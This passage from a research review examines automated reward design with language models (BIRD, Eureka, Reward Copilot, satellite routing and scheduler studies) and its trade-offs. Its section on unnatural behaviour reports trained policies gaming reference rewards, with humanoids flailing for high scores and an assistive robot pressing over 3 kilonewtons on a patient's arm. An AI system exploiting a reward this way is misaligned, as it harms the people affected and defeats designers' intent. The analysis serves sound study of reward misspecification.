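The choices that did not clearly help include general tips on reward design, the simulator's source code, and feedback on each reward term. The last result seems to contradict Eureka's 28.6% drop without such feedback. But the tasks were different, and Claude Opus 5 is much stronger than GPT-4 and may need less guidance. BIRD did not vary the model, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

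They also built two methods of their own by trial and error, which shows that automating reward design has given researchers new choices to tune by hand. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four tasks and stopped when one beat RDA by 0.21 on a success scale from 0 to 1. This version, ERA-U, came second across all 21 tasks. A variant that ranked candidates by the benchmark's own reward instead of by video, ERA-S, came first. Both kept their places when the researchers left out the tasks used during development.

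### Diminishing returns

The researchers attribute the shrinking gains from extra rounds to coefficient tuning. Some methods try to counter this by prompting the language model for larger structural changes.

To measure how much the rewards changed, the researchers calculated each one's distance from the reference reward supplied with the benchmark task. This distance ignores shaping, and it is 0 for two rewards with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On ten tabletop tasks, rewards from three of the four methods started at a distance of about 0.2, and those from the fourth at about 0.3. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten.

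This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a reward can change a lot and stay equally far from the reference. Distance from the reference was also almost uncorrelated with the policy's score. Another likely cause is that many of the tasks were too easy. When the researchers gave Eureka 16 candidates and varied how many rounds it spread them over, the number of rounds made no difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three, which were harder, a single round of 16 did worst. More rounds may therefore be worth running when the early policies are still failing.

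### High scores for unnatural behaviour

Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained policies and rated how fully each policy completed its task and how natural it looked. Their completion ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores on the tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 for robots that assist a patient and 0.26 for humanoids.

The humanoids had to walk or crawl. Of the 67 learned policies that the researchers rated, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward's target, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the policies flailed wildly. To check whether training caused this, the researchers programmed two humanoids by hand, one to hop while facing backwards and one to rock in place. Both earned about as much as the learned policies, so the problem is the reference reward.

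In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's arm. One policy scored well on the reference reward while pressing with more than 3 kilonewtons at one point, about the weight of a 300 kg load and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward's terms for contact force evidently did not prevent this. The policy scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward based on human preferences, which the search did not use.

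Both raters were co-authors of the paper. They did not know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. On the few clips that both rated, their ratings correlated less for naturalness (0.54) than for completion (0.83). These limits matter little for the flailing humanoids, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids were the lowest possible. They matter more for assistive robots, where the raters were often unsure.

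For poor policies, Claude Opus 5's completion ratings from video were about as close to the benchmark score as human ratings were, but for the best policies they were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the human error. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets its least accurate feedback once the policies become good. Video also leaves out important information, such as contact force, and the researchers had to re-render some clips because the camera could not show whether the robot had succeeded. They recommend giving the judge measurements as well as images.

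### The trade-off in the score

These failures all occur because the search keeps whichever candidate scores highest, so anything the score omits can get worse without lowering the score. Suppose an automated search produces schedulers that run between six and ten servers. The search keeps the ten-server scheduler if the score is average latency and the six-server scheduler if it is power. A language model might guess that the operator wants something in between and write a reward for it, but the search would discard the resulting scheduler under either score.

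Automation still makes the operator's decision easier to express. The score applies to finished results, so it can be a rule such as "the lowest power with latency under 50 ms", which picks nine servers without anyone setting an exchange rate between power and latency. The score can also be the worse of two objectives, and the reward code can multiply terms or attach conditions to them. A search might therefore find a compromise that no weighted sum selects, if the language model writes a reward that leads to it.

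### Rewards for computer systems

In *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization* (2024), Tandon, Mishra and colleagues applied this idea to computer systems, where throughput and latency often conflict. They argue that writing a fitness function, as Eureka requires, is as hard as designing the reward. In their system, the operator instead specifies a minimum or maximum, the desired direction and a rank of importance for each metric.

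The language model writes ten rewards per round. After training, the program keeps policies that meet the limits in more than 70% of checks and compares them in pairs. If one policy is better on the most important metric by a set margin, it wins. Otherwise, the program compares the pair on the next metric. The reward used to train the policy with the most wins becomes the starting point for the next revision.

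Operators can probably supply ranks and limits more easily than weights, but the margin can lead to contradictions. Suppose latency ranks first, power ranks second and the margin is 10%:

| Policy | Latency | Power |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 ms | 1.5 kW |
| Y | 107 ms | 1.3 kW |
| Z | 114 ms | 1.1 kW |

Y beats X because their latencies are within 10% of each other and Y uses less power. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because X's latency is 12% lower. Each policy wins once, so no policy ranks first.

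Tandon and colleagues tested the system on Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, by training a policy to adjust four of its settings. The specification for this test contains only one metric, an average throughput of at least 9,500 requests per second. The human-written reward they used for comparison includes latency, but the specification does not, so the test did not require the system to balance throughput against latency.

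The language model's reward gives 1 point for every 100 requests per second and subtracts 1 for each error reply, an exchange rate that nobody had specified. Tandon and colleagues report that their rewards did about as well as Eureka's on a common fitness function and met the specifications more often. The second result is unsurprising because only their system selected rewards for meeting specifications. They describe the evaluation as preliminary.

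### Later work in networking and scheduling

More recent systems set weights for several network objectives, with mixed results. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) automated the reward for routing data through 140 satellites, aiming for high goodput (data delivered per second) and low delay. The language model's feedback included delay, but the search stopped as soon as a candidate reward achieved higher goodput than an expert-written one.

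With both language models they tried, the search reached this target by the third round. Further rounds brought little improvement and mostly made small changes to coefficients, as in BIRD. Each candidate had trained for only 0.2 seconds of simulated time. Casas and colleagues then trained new policies for a full second and tested them for 12 seconds, with ten runs per reward:

| Reward | Goodput (Mbit/s) | Delay |
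|---|---|---|
| Expert-written | 1,452 | 85.7 ms |
| Written with Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,410 | 85.1 ms |
| Written with GPT-5.4 | 1,324 | 88.4 ms |

Both automated rewards exceeded the expert's goodput during the search but fell below it in the longer test. The gap for Claude's reward is well within the variation between runs, which suggests that it roughly matched the expert. Such a drop is expected after choosing a reward based on short, noisy tests.

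A language model can also change the weights while the policy is learning. Li (2026), in *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, tested this on a simulated satellite that divides its bandwidth among 19 areas. The reward has five weights, for data rate, outages, switching, queue overflow and fairness. Four methods set them as traffic shifted between urban, maritime, disaster and mixed patterns:

| Source of the weights | Data rate (Mbit/s) | Outages | Fairness |
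|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 331 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Hand-written rules | 343 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Small neural network | 358 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 192 | 0.31 | 0.68 |

The language model did worst on all three measures. With only three runs per method, the differences between the other three methods are too small to rank them. On traffic patterns that the neural network had not encountered in training, the language model's data rate fell to 45 Mbit/s, compared with 325 Mbit/s for the neural network.

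Li's explanation is that the reward weights set by the language model fluctuated too much. Each change alters the value of future rewards, so the learner has to start correcting its estimates again. This is plausible, particularly because the policy was not weight-conditioned, meaning it did not receive the weights as an input.

The main evidence that changing the weights lowers the data rate is weaker than Li suggests. Nearly constant weights reached 342 Mbit/s and deliberately changing ones only 103, but the weights also differed in size. The weight on switching never exceeded 0.042 in the constant set and went up to 0.96 in the changing one, which could lower the data rate by itself. If the changes were the problem, limiting them to one every 1,000 steps should have helped, but it reduced the rate from 83 to 35 Mbit/s. The experiment shows that this language model chose poor weights, but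 it doesn't establish why they performed poorly.

*Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) describes a drone that collects data from devices on the ground. A language model added a reward term for staying near the centre of the devices, and the drone used less energy than with a manually designed reward. Lower energy use alone doesn't show a better trade-off, since a drone can also save energy by collecting less data.

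In *MorphSched* (2026), a language model writes Linux schedulers directly, without reinforcement learning, and a formula scores them. For services that need quick responses, the latency target is a fraction of the latency under a baseline scheduler. The penalties for missing this target or starving background jobs have much larger weights than the reward for throughput, so no throughput gain can make up for either failure. The researchers set these priorities in the formula, and the language model searches for schedulers that score well under them.

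### Designer time and training time

Automation saves people the work of writing reward code, reading training curves and deciding what to change. The experts who worked on Hungry Thirsty tried an average of 4.1 rewards in an hour, while a BIRD search usually tries 40 without supervision, using roughly 130 language model calls. These studies compare policies, not working hours, so it is uncertain how much time automation saves. Designers also have to spend some of the saved time writing the score and checking the results.

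Every candidate still needs a training run. BIRD's humanoid searches took about 24 hours each on a high-end graphics processor. If the data-centre scheduler takes a day to train, 40 candidates take 40 machine-days. Eight machines could finish in five days, but more machines would not help, because each round of eight candidates depends on the results of the previous round. Eureka's full procedure would take up to 400 machine-days.

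Forty runs is far fewer than the 625 in the earlier grid search, but the grid search included five seeds per setting. BIRD trains only one policy per candidate, so the language model can end up revising a reward that did well by luck. Using fewer candidates can also hurt performance. In Lee and colleagues' test on two tasks, reducing the candidates per round from eight to one lowered RDA's success rate from 100% to 20%.

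Checking rewards before training could make some training runs unnecessary. CARD rejects a new reward that doesn't rank recorded successes above failures, a comparison of rankings similar to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. BIRD tried a similar check, requiring a reward to give an expert's runs a higher return than random behaviour. This check rejected none of about 600 candidates, so a useful one would need harder comparisons, such as between a gentle push and a throw.

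A finished search also gives the operator only one trade-off. If a new contract lowers the latency limit from 50 ms to 42 ms, the nine-server policy no longer qualifies, and the operator has to change the score and search again. A weight-conditioned policy could move to ten servers without retraining, and a language model could write its reward terms.
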